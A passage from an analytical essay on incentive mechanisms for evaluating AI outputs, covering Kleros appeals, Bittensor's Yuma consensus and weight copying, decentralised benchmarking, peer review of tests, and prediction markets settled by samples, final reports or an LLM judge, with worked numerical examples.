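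Kleros tries to attract outsiders to appeals by offering a financial reward. In one of its arrangements, people can fund either side of an appeal, and the winning side's funders share an extra stake put up by the losing side's funders. If only one side raises its full amount, that side wins by default.

Suppose the next panel's fees are 35, and the extra stake is 70 for the side that lost the first round and 35 for the side that won it. Someone who funds the loser risks 105 to gain 35, so she needs to be at least 75% sure that the loser will win the next round. If everybody puts the chance at 60%, no outsider will fund the loser, and the first ruling stands even though everybody thinks it is probably wrong. Lesaege and colleagues accept that some cases will be too uncertain for anyone to fund.

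Outside funding also complicates settlements. If the client and the developer agree to split the money during an appeal, they may no longer care about the ruling, but jurors and funders can still gain or lose money from it. Lesaege and colleagues therefore want the dispute to be able to continue without the original parties. That would also limit what an attacker can achieve by paying the loser to abandon the dispute.

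### Predicting the last panel

Because the last ruling settles every panel's payments, a juror on the first panel has to predict what the last one will decide. If she gives option o a probability r of being the final ruling, voting for it earns her on average

r(φ + ψ) − (1 − r)λ,

where φ is her share of the fees and ψ her share of other jurors' penalties. Schuh treats r and these shares as unaffected by her own vote, and she then does best to vote for whichever option is most likely to win in the end.

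On a small panel, the size of her share matters too. Suppose a juror finds the open log file but expects the other two to vote "sound". If her own panel's majority settled the payments, she would lose 200 by reporting the defect. Under Accord's rule, she gains 415 if an appeal goes her way and loses 200 if it doesn't. Voting "sound" earns her 5 either way, because Accord returns the penalties to jurors who revealed their votes when no one on the panel backed the final ruling. Reporting the defect is therefore worthwhile if she thinks the final ruling has more than a one-in-three chance of agreeing with her. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

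The possibility of appeal also gives jurors less reason to copy early votes. A juror who learns that her colleagues have voted the wrong way can vote against them and collect their penalties if a later panel corrects the decision. But expecting an appeal can also make her more willing to take a bribe, because she knows that her own vote won't decide the case. Kleros' *cryptoeconomic deep dive doges on trial* notes that in the basic game, which lacks these larger rewards for dissent, such a juror always does better to accept the p+ε bribe.

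The last panel has no later ruling to predict. Its 31 jurors earn money by agreeing with one another, so they have the same reasons to hide a rare defect as voters in an open vote. If jurors on the first panel foresee this, they will hide the defect too. Appeals help when later jurors are more likely to recognise the truth than earlier ones, for instance because someone bribed the first panel or an appellant has found the line of code that writes to the log file. Accord lets each appeal add new evidence, and checking one line of code is much easier for 31 jurors than searching a whole patch.

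If the dispute is over whether a contractor counts as an "outsider", new evidence might not help settle it. A specialist on the first panel may then vote for the reading of the company's question that she expects a larger panel with less knowledge of software to choose, instead of her own.

### Kleros's record

Most published figures on Kleros measure how much people use it. *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum* reports more than 1,500 disputes since 2019. Aragon Court, which works in much the same way, had settled fewer than 50 according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). These counts don't show how often jurors were right, or how often appeals corrected their mistakes. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, find Kleros a promising complement to ordinary courts but warn of possible bias in who becomes a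 juror and of people taking part to speculate. There is even less evidence on Accord. Schuh's evaluation plots the two formulas and simulates 200,000 draws, without real jurors.

In a Kleros pilot called Doges on Trial, jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of an internet joke. Kleros reports in *Doges on Trial Part 3* that most cases were unanimous. It calculates that someone who always voted "doge" would have had a net loss of 78.3 deposits, a worse result than another attack strategy it examined.

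So voting without looking would have been expensive, as the design intends. But jurors could see the answer in the picture at a glance, which is probably why they agreed so often. Finding a data leak in unfamiliar code would take them much more work, and if all three jurors missed it, their vote would still be unanimous.

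## Networks that score AI models by staked consensus

Some networks have staked evaluators score many AI models continuously, whereas courts and oracles settle one question at a time. These networks pay each evaluator according to how closely her scores match everyone else's. The largest is Bittensor, a collection of markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. In each subnet, providers (Bittensor calls them miners) do the work, and staked evaluators called validators score it. Other token holders can lend their stake to a validator in return for part of her income.

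*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Bittensor's currency, TAO (unrelated to the verification scheme of the same name), was worth $3.4 billion in total. Providers get 41% of the new tokens each subnet receives, validators get 41% and the subnet's owner gets 18%. The scores determine how the first two shares are divided among individual providers and validators.

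### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Suppose two providers, X and Y, write software patches, and three validators, A, B and C, score them. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 between the providers. A and B read the patches and prefer X's. C is secretly in business with Y.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rule for combining the scores. The consensus score for provider j is the highest score w that validators with at least half the stake support:

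the largest w for which Σ_i S_i · [W_ij ≥ w] ≥ 0.5,

where S_i is validator i's share of the stake, W_ij is the score she gives j, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system then cuts any score above the consensus down to it. Scores below the consensus stay as they are.

| | A (40% of stake) | B (25%) | C (35%) | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
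| Score for Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| X after the cut | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Y after the cut | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Weight left after the cut | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| Share of validators' pay | 48% | 33% | 19% | |
| Pay relative to stake | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.53 | |

Each provider's pay is proportional to the sum of its remaining scores, weighted by stake. That sum is 0.49 for X and 0.26 for Y, so X gets 65% of the providers' tokens and Y gets 35%. Without the cut, Y would have received 47%.

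A validator earns a share of what each provider earns. Its claim on provider j is its contribution to j's total (its stake S_i times its remaining score for j) divided by that total. Bittensor calls these claims bonds, although they are shares of income rather than collateral. A validator's pay for a single round is the sum of each claim times that provider's pay, which is proportional to the validator's stake times the weight it has left after the cut. C loses nearly half of what its stake would otherwise earn, but none of the stake itself. Its power shrinks only because the other validators' stakes grow faster.

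A also earns less per token than B, although both are honest, because A scored X slightly higher than the consensus did and earned nothing for the excess.

Claims build up slowly, which rewards validators who agree early with the eventual consensus. In the standard version, each round's claim is 10% of the newly calculated claim plus 90% of the old one. Suppose A and B hold all the claims on a new provider when C starts scoring it as highly as they do. C's newly calculated claim is 35% of the total, but C holds only 3.5% after one round and about 18% after seven.

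At the default settings, though, a validator profits from backing a provider early only when the majority backs it too. If one validator backs a new provider while everyone else scores it zero, the consensus score is zero, so the system cuts her score to zero and she gets no claim. Subnets can choose a softer penalty, which applies only part of the cut to validators' claims. The lone validator would then hold all the claims on the provider and profit if the others later backed it. Bittensor's documentation mentions this kind of exploration as a reason against the full penalty, which remains the default.

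Now suppose C is honest, and B and C both score the providers 0.7 and 0.3. A discovers that Y's patches write customer records to an open log file, so she scores X 1 and Y 0. Bittensor cuts her score for X to 0.7, and she earns 30% less per token than B and C. Her low score for Y still counts, and Y's share of the providers' pay falls from 30% to about 20%, whereas in a majority vote her dissent would have changed nothing.

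### What the consensus guarantee covers

*Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring* (Luus, Steeves and colleagues, 2023) models a contest between honest validators and a cabal, each with its own providers. The honest side scores everyone correctly, while the cabal can give its own providers any score it likes. The aim is to keep the honest side's share of new tokens at least as large as its share of the stake, because otherwise the cabal would eventually take over.

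The 2023 paper concludes that honest validators keep their position if they hold at least 60% of the stake and their providers supply at least 75% of the value. Below those levels, an attacker with 40% of the stake and just over 25% of the useful work could gradually gain control. The paper used a repeated weighted average to find the consensus, whereas Bittensor now uses the half-of-stake rule described above.

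In a simplified example, the honest side has 60% of the stake and 75% of the value, its validators all agree, and the cabal gives all its weight to its own providers. Without the current rule's cut, the honest side would receive 52.5% of the new tokens, so its share of the stake would shrink. With the cut, it receives 75%.

This protection weakens when honest validators disagree, because a cabal can hide exaggerated scores among the honest ones. Bittensor reports simulations of networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. To preserve a 60% honest stake, honest providers had to supply 60% of the value if validators on the same side scored identically, 67% if the standard deviation of scores was 20% of the mean, and 73% if it was 40%. Bittensor reports that real deviations are typically between 20% and 40% of the mean.

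The guarantee covers who keeps control, but not whether the scores are right. Both versions assume that honest validators set "objectively correct" weights, which requires them to be unbribed, sincere and always competent. This is an odd assumption for a system that Bittensor designed for work whose value is subjective. If validators with 60% of the stake sincerely overlook the leak in Y's patches, the rule treats those who found it as it would treat a colluding minority.

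### Copying the consensus

A validator can earn more by not evaluating anything. In the first example, if C copies the consensus of 0.7 and 0.3, it loses none of its weight and earns 11% more per token than A. It also saves the cost of reading patches.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, proves under simplifying assumptions that repeating the consensus maximises a validator's pay in a single round. The scores were public, so copiers could calculate the consensus and submit it. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says many large validators did this and earned more per token than any single honest validator. As validators holding more of the stake copy, the consensus depends on fewer people, and bad providers can keep their income for longer.

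Bittensor mainly counters score copying by delaying publication. Validators commit to their scores, which stay sealed for one or more rounds, so copiers can only use old ones. Subnet owners choose the length of the delay. According to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, the version that encrypts scores for a set number of rounds launched in December 2024.

This works only if providers' performance changes during the delay. Opentensor's proof that copying loses money uses an example in which the correct scores switch at random between two states, so old scores are wrong half the time. Real rankings may hardly change. If the consensus has shifted by 5 points since the copied scores were published, a copier loses only about 5% of its weight, while an honest validator like A loses 10% through ordinary disagreement. Bittensor concedes that when rankings are too static, "nothing can prevent weight copying",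 and advises owners to design subnets in which providers must keep improving. That suits competitions to build better models, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know which of two stable products is safer.

Copying may continue even if it earns less than honest work. A copier who gave up could lend its stake to an honest validator, but the validator by default keeps 18% of the income. Copying is therefore the better option until it earns less than 82% of what honest validators earn per token. If honest validators typically keep 95% of their weight after the cut, the consensus would have to move by about 22 points during the delay to push copying below that threshold.

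Opentensor tested sealing by replaying historical scores with an artificial copier that held 5% of the stake in each subnet. The delay reduced the copier's pay, but a replay can't show how real copiers would adapt. About six weeks later, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed adjusting how fast claims build up for each provider, to increase the copier's losses until evaluating or lending became the better choice. This suggests Opentensor did not expect delay alone to be enough everywhere.

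The evidence from live use is weaker. In TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, a staking company says the gap in returns between copiers and other validators is now "negligible", thanks to these protocol changes and its own method of choosing validators. The company has an interest in making this claim. Even if it is right, equal returns before costs favour the copier, because the honest validator pays for evaluations.

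Opentensor recommended sealing mainly for work whose true quality becomes known later, such as weather forecasts. For images and text summaries, whose true quality may never become known, the paper suggested peer prediction instead. It also mentioned hiding test items with known answers among the work, with a penalty for failing one that is inversely proportional to how often they appear, but left this idea for later research.

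### Who holds the stake

The guarantee holds only if honest participants hold at least 60% of the stake, but in most subnets a small share of wallets holds the majority. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

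These percentages overstate the concentration somewhat, because most of the wallets belong to providers, who don't need a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Validators also vote with stake that others have lent them, so a large validator isn't necessarily rich. But the lenders don't choose the scores, and one person can control several wallets. The median subnet was about as concentrated, measured by the sum of squared shares, as one with eleven equal holders, six of whom would have a majority.

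Lui and Sun also report that rewards correlate much more strongly with stake than with performance. For validators, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 for stake and about 0.50 for performance. For providers, it was between 0.50 and 0.80 for stake and between 0.10 and 0.30 for performance. Lui and Sun conclude that rewards are misaligned with quality.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the performance scores measure agreement. A validator's score measures how closely she follows the consensus, and a provider's score measures how much validators agree about the provider. Nobody checked the work independently. The high correlation for validators also comes partly from the pay formula. It multiplies stake by remaining weight, and stakes vary far more than remaining weights do. The formula for providers doesn't include their own stake, but the correlation may arise because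 successful providers accumulate the tokens they earn.

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, suggest giving performance more influence over pay, but with this measure of performance, that would reward conformity more strongly. They also suggest capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could avoid the cap by splitting her stake among many wallets, unless the subnet made that expensive.

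Their data end just before Bittensor introduced a separate token for each subnet and changed how it divides new tokens among subnets, so stake may be distributed differently now. The March 2026 figures show that the network has grown, but not whether control of it has become less concentrated.

### InfiCoEvalChain: agreeing on a test score

In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which evaluators run standard tests with known answers, whereas Bittensor's validators may have to judge the work itself. The system is meant to solve the problem of noisy scores. When the researchers ran the same model ten times on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, its scores had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, while the scores of the top ten models on the leaderboard had a standard deviation of only 0.91. A single run may therefore put two models in the wrong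 order.

Evaluators stake tokens, run a model on part of a test and submit sealed scores. The system opens the scores, finds the median M and gives each evaluator a weight of

exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²),

where s is her score and σ is 1 to 1.5 times the median distance from M. The evaluators then divide 100 tokens in proportion to their weights. If five of them report 80, 83, 84, 85 and 86, and σ is 1, they earn about 0, 26, 43, 26 and 6 tokens.

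σ shrinks as evaluators agree more closely, so someone always looks like an outlier. If honest scores follow a normal distribution and σ is at its narrowest, about one honest evaluator in twenty scores more than two standard deviations from the median and earns at most about 1% of the top reward. In a simulation of the rewards, roughly 3% of evaluators received almost nothing. Yang and colleagues describe no dishonest evaluators in the experiment, so these were presumably ordinary runs that happened to come out differently, though the paper presents them as outliers the system caught.

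They did test whether combining many runs gives steadier scores, varying the graphics processors, the settings that control a model's randomness, and the parts of each test. For the five smaller models with detailed results, the average standard deviation on HumanEval fell by a factor of 3.7, from 1.92 to 0.51. But each decentralised figure is an average of ten results, and averaging ten independent runs would reduce the deviation by a factor of about 3.2 even on one company's own computers.

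Decentralised testing can shift a model's score as well as make it steadier. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, Qwen-3-14B averaged 55% with centralised testing and 43% with the decentralised method, presumably because the settings differed. The median of many runs is a good estimate of how a model performs under the mixture of settings in those runs, but a buyer may use a different mixture.

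The answer keys provide the ground truth for scoring a model, but the reward rule includes no check that an evaluator ran the test. Sealing prevents her from copying this round's scores, but she could skip the computation and submit the model's published score. The system gives every evaluator questions of similar overall difficulty, which makes the comparison fair but also makes the published score a better guess. Yang and colleagues did not test the rewards against evaluators who guess, collude or lie.

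### PeerBench: reviewing the test itself

An answer key may be wrong, or a test may favour one company's model. PeerBench, the prototype that Wohnig and colleagues describe, therefore has people review the tests. A contributor submits a secret test together with a program that marks the answers, and runs it on the registered models. At least three randomly assigned reviewers see small parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. Their ratings, weighted by reputation, give the test's quality, and its weight in the models' scores is

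max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)),

where r is the contributor's reputation. An established contributor gets considerable benefit of the doubt. With a reputation of 200, a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still has a weight of 0.25.

A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between her ratings and the consensus ratings of the same tests. Suppose the consensus on five tests is 2, 1, 1, 0 and 2, and a reviewer agrees on the first four but rates the fifth −1 because she finds that its answer key is wrong. Her correlation falls from 1 to about 0.1. With one such dissent in twenty tests with the same pattern of ratings, it would fall to about 0.7. Wohnig and colleagues would slash collateral for "systematic" deviation, so a single dissent might be safe for an experienced reviewer. But they don't say what the threshold is, and a reviewer who is unusually good at finding flawed tests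 will deviate systematically.

Reviewers can also see the ratings others have already given the same test. This can help if earlier reviewers explain what they found, but it also makes copying easy when reputation depends on agreement. The design does not seal ratings to prevent this.

PeerBench has more ways to bring in ground truth than the other two systems. Reviewers can re-run the marking program to check reported scores against the logs. The platform also eventually retires each test and publishes it in full, with the reviews and the models' answers. Anyone can then look for mistakes, and a central server can act on misconduct that the reviewers missed. But the reputation formula doesn't use what people find after publication, so a reviewer who was right about a faulty answer key doesn't automatically regain her reputation.

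Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype but report no experiment on the slashing rule, and they ask others to analyse its incentives. Publishing the tests would make one such experiment fairly easy. Researchers could compare reviewers' original ratings with the faults people later find in the tests, to see whether reviewers who disagreed with the consensus were wrong more often than those who followed it.

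## Prediction markets on the quality of AI outputs

PeerBench's formula lowers the reputation of a reviewer who is the only one to notice a faulty answer key. A prediction market would pay her for noticing it, because betting on a fact is most profitable before other people know it. The billing company could open a market on whether its patch has a serious defect, let engineers bet, and read the price as the probability of a defect. But somebody has to settle the bets, and for most judgements of AI outputs, no later event automatically shows who was right.

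### A market that needs only one trader

On Polymarket, a trader needs somebody to take the other side of her bet. A market on a single patch might attract only two or three engineers, who could wait a long time for a trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) introduced market scoring rules, under which an automated market maker always trades, even if there is only one trader. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) further develops the best-known version, the logarithmic rule.

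Under this rule, a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from q to q′ receives

b · log(q′/q)

if that outcome occurs. If the amount is negative, she pays it. The logarithm is natural, and b, the liquidity parameter, sets how much money is at stake. Suppose b is 100, the price of "defect" is 0.5, and an engineer moves it to 0.9:

- If there is a defect, she earns 100 · log(0.9/0.5) = 58.8.
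- If there isn't, she loses 160.9, because 100 · log(0.1/0.5) = −160.9.

On a trading screen, this would look like buying 219.7 shares for 160.9 in total, where each share pays 1 if the patch has a defect.

A trader who is 90% sure of a defect can expect to earn 36.8 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9, more than she would from any other final price. If she is only 80% sure, moving it to 0.8 earns 19.3 on average, while moving it to 0.9 earns 14.8. Each trader's payment depends on how much she improves on the previous price, so the company's total loss depends only on the first and last prices. Starting from 0.5, it can't lose more than 100 · log 2 = 69.3, however many people trade.

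This rule solves the problem that made voters hide rare defects. In the earlier example, with one patch in ten defective and checks that are right 80% of the time, the price starts at 0.10. An engineer whose check flags a defect raises the price to 0.31 and expects to earn 16.4. Later flags raise it further.

The market also draws readers to doubtful patches. At a price of 0.10, a check earns 7.3 on average, more than the 5 it costs to read the patch. After one flag, the next reader can expect to earn 16.6. But if the first check finds nothing, the price falls to 0.027 and the next reader can expect only 2.2. Nobody else then reads the patch, so the market misses one defect in five at this step. To attract a second reader, the company would have to raise b to about 231. A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, makes the general point that b should reflect how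 important the question is.

### The price predicts the settlement

This assumes that the market pays out on whether the patch really has a defect. A trader does best to move the price to her own probability that the market will declare a defect.

If a vote settles the market and the voters always call the output sound, an engineer who has found the open log file makes money by betting against a defect. If an expert settles it and would overlook the log file 40% of the time, she should push the price of a defect no higher than 0.6, even if she is certain the file is there. Polymarket's traders similarly priced the likely verdict in the bitcoin market. The scoring rule rewards traders for reporting what they believe the settlement will be, so how well the price tracks the defect depends on how well the settlement does.

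### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to settle a market is to pay experts to review the output. Suppose the company opens markets on 100 patches and, after trading ends, has experts review five chosen at random, at 200 per review. It cancels the bets on the other 95. Reviews then cost an average of 10 per patch instead of 200.

But the engineer's expected profit falls from 36.8 to 1.84, because her bet counts only 5% of the time, and she no longer has a reason to read the patch. The company has to multiply every payoff by 20 to restore the original incentive. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 then earns her 1,176 or loses her 3,219 if experts review the patch, and pays nothing if they don't.

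She therefore has to lock up 3,219 instead of 160.9. If she couldn't cover the loss, she would be betting partly with the company's money. At 10% annual interest, locking this up for six weeks costs 37, which wipes out her expected profit. The bet is also riskier, with a standard deviation of about 336 instead of 66.

A smaller multiplier may be enough if the original market paid more than it needed to. For a patch with even odds and a check that is right 90% of the time, a multiplier of 2.7 covers the 5 it costs to read the patch, and the engineer has to lock up only about 437.

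Traders who bet on many patches also need less capital per patch. If the company commits to reviewing exactly five of the 100, an engineer who makes the same trade on all of them can lose on at most five, or 16,094 in total. That is no more than she could lose in 100 ordinary markets, whereas covering each bet separately would take 321,900. Hanson's 2003 paper treats this as a general design problem, in which traders must be able to cover their bets but the market shouldn't needlessly stop them from using earlier bets as collateral. A trader who understands only one patch, and so bets only on that one, must still cover her full possible loss.

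If the company reviewed only patches with a high price, nobody would lose money for keeping the price of a defective patch low, because the experts would never look at it. In markets that guide decisions, every action must similarly have some chance of being chosen (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*). The company can still review suspicious patches more often if it adjusts the multiplier. A patch with a 50% chance of review needs a multiplier of 2, and one with a 5% chance needs 20.

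### Paying traders by the last report

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that needs no experts at all. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and each give a probability once. After every report the market ends with probability α. The last k participants get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid as if the final report, r, were the true probability:

b · [r · log(q′/q) + (1 − r) · log((1 − q′)/(1 − q))].

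If the engineer moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9, she earns 47.8 when the last report is 0.95 and loses 73.1 when it is 0.4.

The last participant has seen everything the engineer revealed, plus the evidence of everyone who came after her. So if the engineer reports honestly and the others believe her, her best guess of the last participant's probability is her own probability.

However, a participant might do better by misleading the others. In an example from the paper, the market starts at 0.5, and the first participant's evidence will lead her to believe either 0.49 or 0.99. The second participant knows almost nothing. If the first believes 0.49 and reports it, they agree on a number near one half, which scores −0.693. If she reports 0.99 instead, the second participant believes her and also reports about 0.99, which scores −0.055. She lies because the rule gives a higher score to confident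 agreement than to uncertain agreement.

This is why the last k participants don't count. With enough independent evidence between her report and the final one, a lie has too little influence to pay off. By the paper's formula, six later checks are enough if each is right 80% of the time. For the log file that only 40% of readers would notice, with false alarms on 1% of sound patches, the formula gives 58, though fewer may be enough. If each of those 58 readers needs a fee of 5, the company spends 290 on one patch before paying anyone for the accuracy of a report.

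Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, everybody repeats the same number regardless of the evidence, but the participants whom the rule scores earn nothing, except possibly the first. Most peer-prediction rules do worse than this on a single question.

The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Readers who all consult the same AI model would violate the independence assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest studying costly effort next, and say the most important step is to test the mechanism on real people. They also mention that a designer with k trusted people could place them at the end of the market. This would make the market more reliable, but it requires the trusted experts that the design was meant to avoid.

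*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, calls "market" a misnomer here, because everyone trades with a market maker and the scheme is closer to sequential peer prediction. It is also sceptical of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, and describes such a market as a bubble without fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market this way on whether scientific findings would replicate, because the replications took too long. The prices had correctly predicted 75% of the replication outcomes, but the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so this is little evidence of how people trade when they know the final price will settle them.

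### Evidence Markets: settling on submitted tests

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that settles bets using evidence that the traders supply. Its running example is the question "Which model is better at task X?" The question has no natural date for an answer, and fixed benchmarks are expensive and tend to leak into the models' training data.

Suppose the billing company wants to know whether model A or model B is better at finding data leaks. Traders can bet on either model, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Each accepted question counts for whichever models answer it correctly. When K questions have accumulated, the market calculates the fraction θ that each model got right and draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to

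exp(θ/τ).

The paper calls τ the temperature. When it is low, the better-scoring model is almost certain to win, and when it is high, the draw is close to a coin toss.

**Paying for questions.** The market uses the logarithmic rule, but b falls as the quality of the accumulated evidence rises. A trader who lowers it from b to b′ and moves the winner's price from q to q′ earns

b′ · log q′ − b · log q.

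Suppose each model's price is 0.5 and a trader submits questions that lower b from 100 to 90 without changing the price. She earns 6.9 whichever model wins, so she takes no risk by contributing evidence. If A's price were 0.9, the same evidence would earn her only 3.3 on average. The market therefore pays most for evidence when the winner is most uncertain. The company's maximum loss remains 69.3.

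A question improves the evidence more when it separates the models better. Its score is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right, or zero if no model gets it right. With two models, a question scores above zero only if exactly one of them answers it correctly.

Hossain and colleagues note that, in the version with shares, new evidence changes the prices even if nobody buys anything. If A's price is 0.90 and b falls from 100 to 90, the price rises to 0.92, even if the new questions favour B. Somebody has to trade to bring it back down.

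**The cost of preventing selective evidence.** A trader who has bet on A would like to submit only the questions that A answers correctly. Hossain and colleagues prove that, if she holds E questions, withholding some of them can change the models' chances of winning by at most

E/(τK)

in total, adding up the changes for all the models. With two models, each one's chance changes by at most half of this. The company can make the effect as small as it likes by raising τ, but the settlement then becomes more random.

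The table shows this for a trader with 50 of 1,000 questions, when A gets 90% right and B gets 60%. The last column gives the expected profit of someone who knows both scores in advance and bets when the price is 0.5 and b is 100.

| τ | Most that withholding can change A's chance | Chance that A wins the draw | Profit from knowing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 points | 99.8% | 67.6 |
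| 0.5 | 5 points | 65% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 51% | 0.04 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the worse model wins more than a third of the time, and knowing the scores is worth barely more than it costs to read a patch. Limiting the change in probabilities doesn't directly limit how much money a trader can gain. By the paper's formula for that gain, keeping it below 10 requires a temperature of about 2.6, at which A wins only 53% of the time.

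Hossain and colleagues reply that the company needn't care who wins the draw, because as long as traders submit all their questions, it can compare the raw scores and choose A. This is a good answer for a company that mainly wants a test set. But the betting then becomes a way to pay for questions, and the price no longer estimates which model is better.

The guarantee also depends on the number of questions the largest trader holds. Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence and don't pay to acquire it. A vendor with a language model could write 1,000 questions, try them on both models, and submit the 300 that favour its own model. To keep the bound at 5 points for a trader with 1,000 questions, the company would need a temperature of 10, and A would win 50.7% of the time. The vendor could also divide the questions among many accounts, so that the company underestimates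 how many the vendor holds.

When an outside event will settle the bets, Hossain and colleagues rate evidence by how far it changes a language model's forecast. Traders then have no reason to withhold evidence, because the evidence can't affect the outcome. However, the rating treats every change as an improvement, so a submission that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 and another that moves it back would both earn money.

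### Bidding to contest a ruling

Hossain and colleagues use a language model as a judge to keep irrelevant, incorrect and duplicate questions out of the test set. The judge accepts or rejects each question and explains why. Traders then have a limited time to bid for the right to dispute the decision, and each bid is the stake the trader is willing to risk. The right is sold in a second-price auction, so the highest bidder wins but normally stakes only the second-highest bid. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the judge decides again after reviewing the whole exchange. If the judge reverses its decision, the winner gets the stake back and a small reward from the platform's fees. Otherwise, the winner loses the stake.

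So the same judge decides the appeal, with only a new argument to consider. In Kleros, an appeal also brings in new jurors, who may notice what the first panel missed. If the judge accepted a wrong answer because it was wrong about how the billing software writes its logs, the same error may lead it to misjudge the counter-argument, and the stake doesn't give anyone the power to overrule it.

Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader who knows the judge made a mistake can expect to profit from a dispute, while an uninformed trader has nothing to gain and won't dispute. The paper gives no figures for the stake or the reward, but suppose a trader must stake 100 to win 10. A dispute is then profitable on average only if the chance that the judge will reverse its decision is above 100/110, or about 91%. A trader who is certain that the judge was wrong, but only 80% confident that it will reverse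 its decision, won't dispute.

Now suppose A's vendor will win a contract worth 50,000 if its model wins the draw. With 1,000 questions, a temperature of 0.05 and two models that are nearly level, removing one question that only B answers correctly raises A's chance by about half a percentage point. That is worth 250 to the vendor. Disputing the question is profitable if the judge is more than 28% likely to give way, even if the vendor has no reason to think the question is faulty. The claim about uninformed traders therefore holds only for people who don't care about the result. (In a small market without such a contract, the problem is slight. Someone with 220 shares of A would gain about 1 from removing the question.)

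The auction can also help a wrong decision survive. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a question that favours B, and an engineer is 95% sure she can get the decision reversed. With a reward of 10, she can stake up to 190 without expecting a loss. The vendor can outbid her, write a deliberately weak counter-argument and lose about 190 to protect an advantage worth 250. Letting several people dispute the same decision would make this harder.

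Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge is a central point of failure and that making the procedure safe for a market with real money would take substantial work. They expect errors to become rarer as language models improve. They prove their results about incentives but report no trial of the market or the disputes.

### When the arbiters also trade

Hossain and colleagues use a language model partly because human verifiers might have bets, as many UMA voters did. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) calculates how much it would cost to keep verifiers with bets honest.

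In their model, a group of m arbiters, some of whom may have traded, reports the outcome after trading ends. Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who report "yes". If seven out of ten report a defect, a share in "defect" pays 0.70. One arbiter can therefore change the value of a share by only 1/m, whereas in a close majority vote she could change it from 0 to 1. The rule also settles every question, however badly worded, but traders are then openly betting on what the arbiters will report.

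A trading fee pays for a peer-prediction reward that makes honest reports more profitable than false ones. Let n be the number of shares an arbiter holds, and δ the difference that her own evidence makes to the probability that another arbiter reports "yes". By lying she gains n/m on her shares and loses κδ/2 of her expected reward, where κ sets the size of the reward. Honesty is therefore her best reply to honest colleagues if

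κ ≥ 2n/(mδ).

Suppose the engineer with 219.7 shares in "defect" is one of ten arbiters, and her check finds nothing. If she reports a defect anyway, she gains about 22 on her shares. In the rare-defect example, δ is 0.385 − 0.216 = 0.169, so κ has to be about 260. Honest arbiters would then earn about 64 each on average, or 640 altogether. The total is much larger than 22 because the system can't identify who holds shares, so it has to pay every arbiter as if she might be the engineer. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total, because although each has less influence on the result and needs a smaller reward, there are more of them to pay.

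Freeman and colleagues calculate that realistic fees can cover these payments in large markets with clear questions. A fee of roughly 4% to 5% is enough if each arbiter's evidence fully predicts what the others will report (δ = 1) and no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money at risk. That is the fee in the worst case, where arbiters can trade repeatedly and buy all their shares at the lowest possible price. If each arbiter trades only once, a similar fee is enough even if an arbiter accounts for 2% of the money.

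A market on one patch would be smaller and less clear. With δ at 0.169, the worst-case formula gives a fee of 11.5% when the largest arbiter accounts for 0.1% of the money and 41% when she accounts for 1%, and few people would trade at such fees.

The guarantee requires a limit on how much any arbiter can bet, so Freeman and colleagues suggest choosing the arbiters after the market closes. Traders then can't easily buy shares in a market they plan to decide. This doesn't help against a vendor's employee, whose interest in the verdict comes from outside the market. Freeman and colleagues also acknowledge that arbiters might settle on uninformative reports that pay them more than honest ones.

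### A market in what somebody will believe

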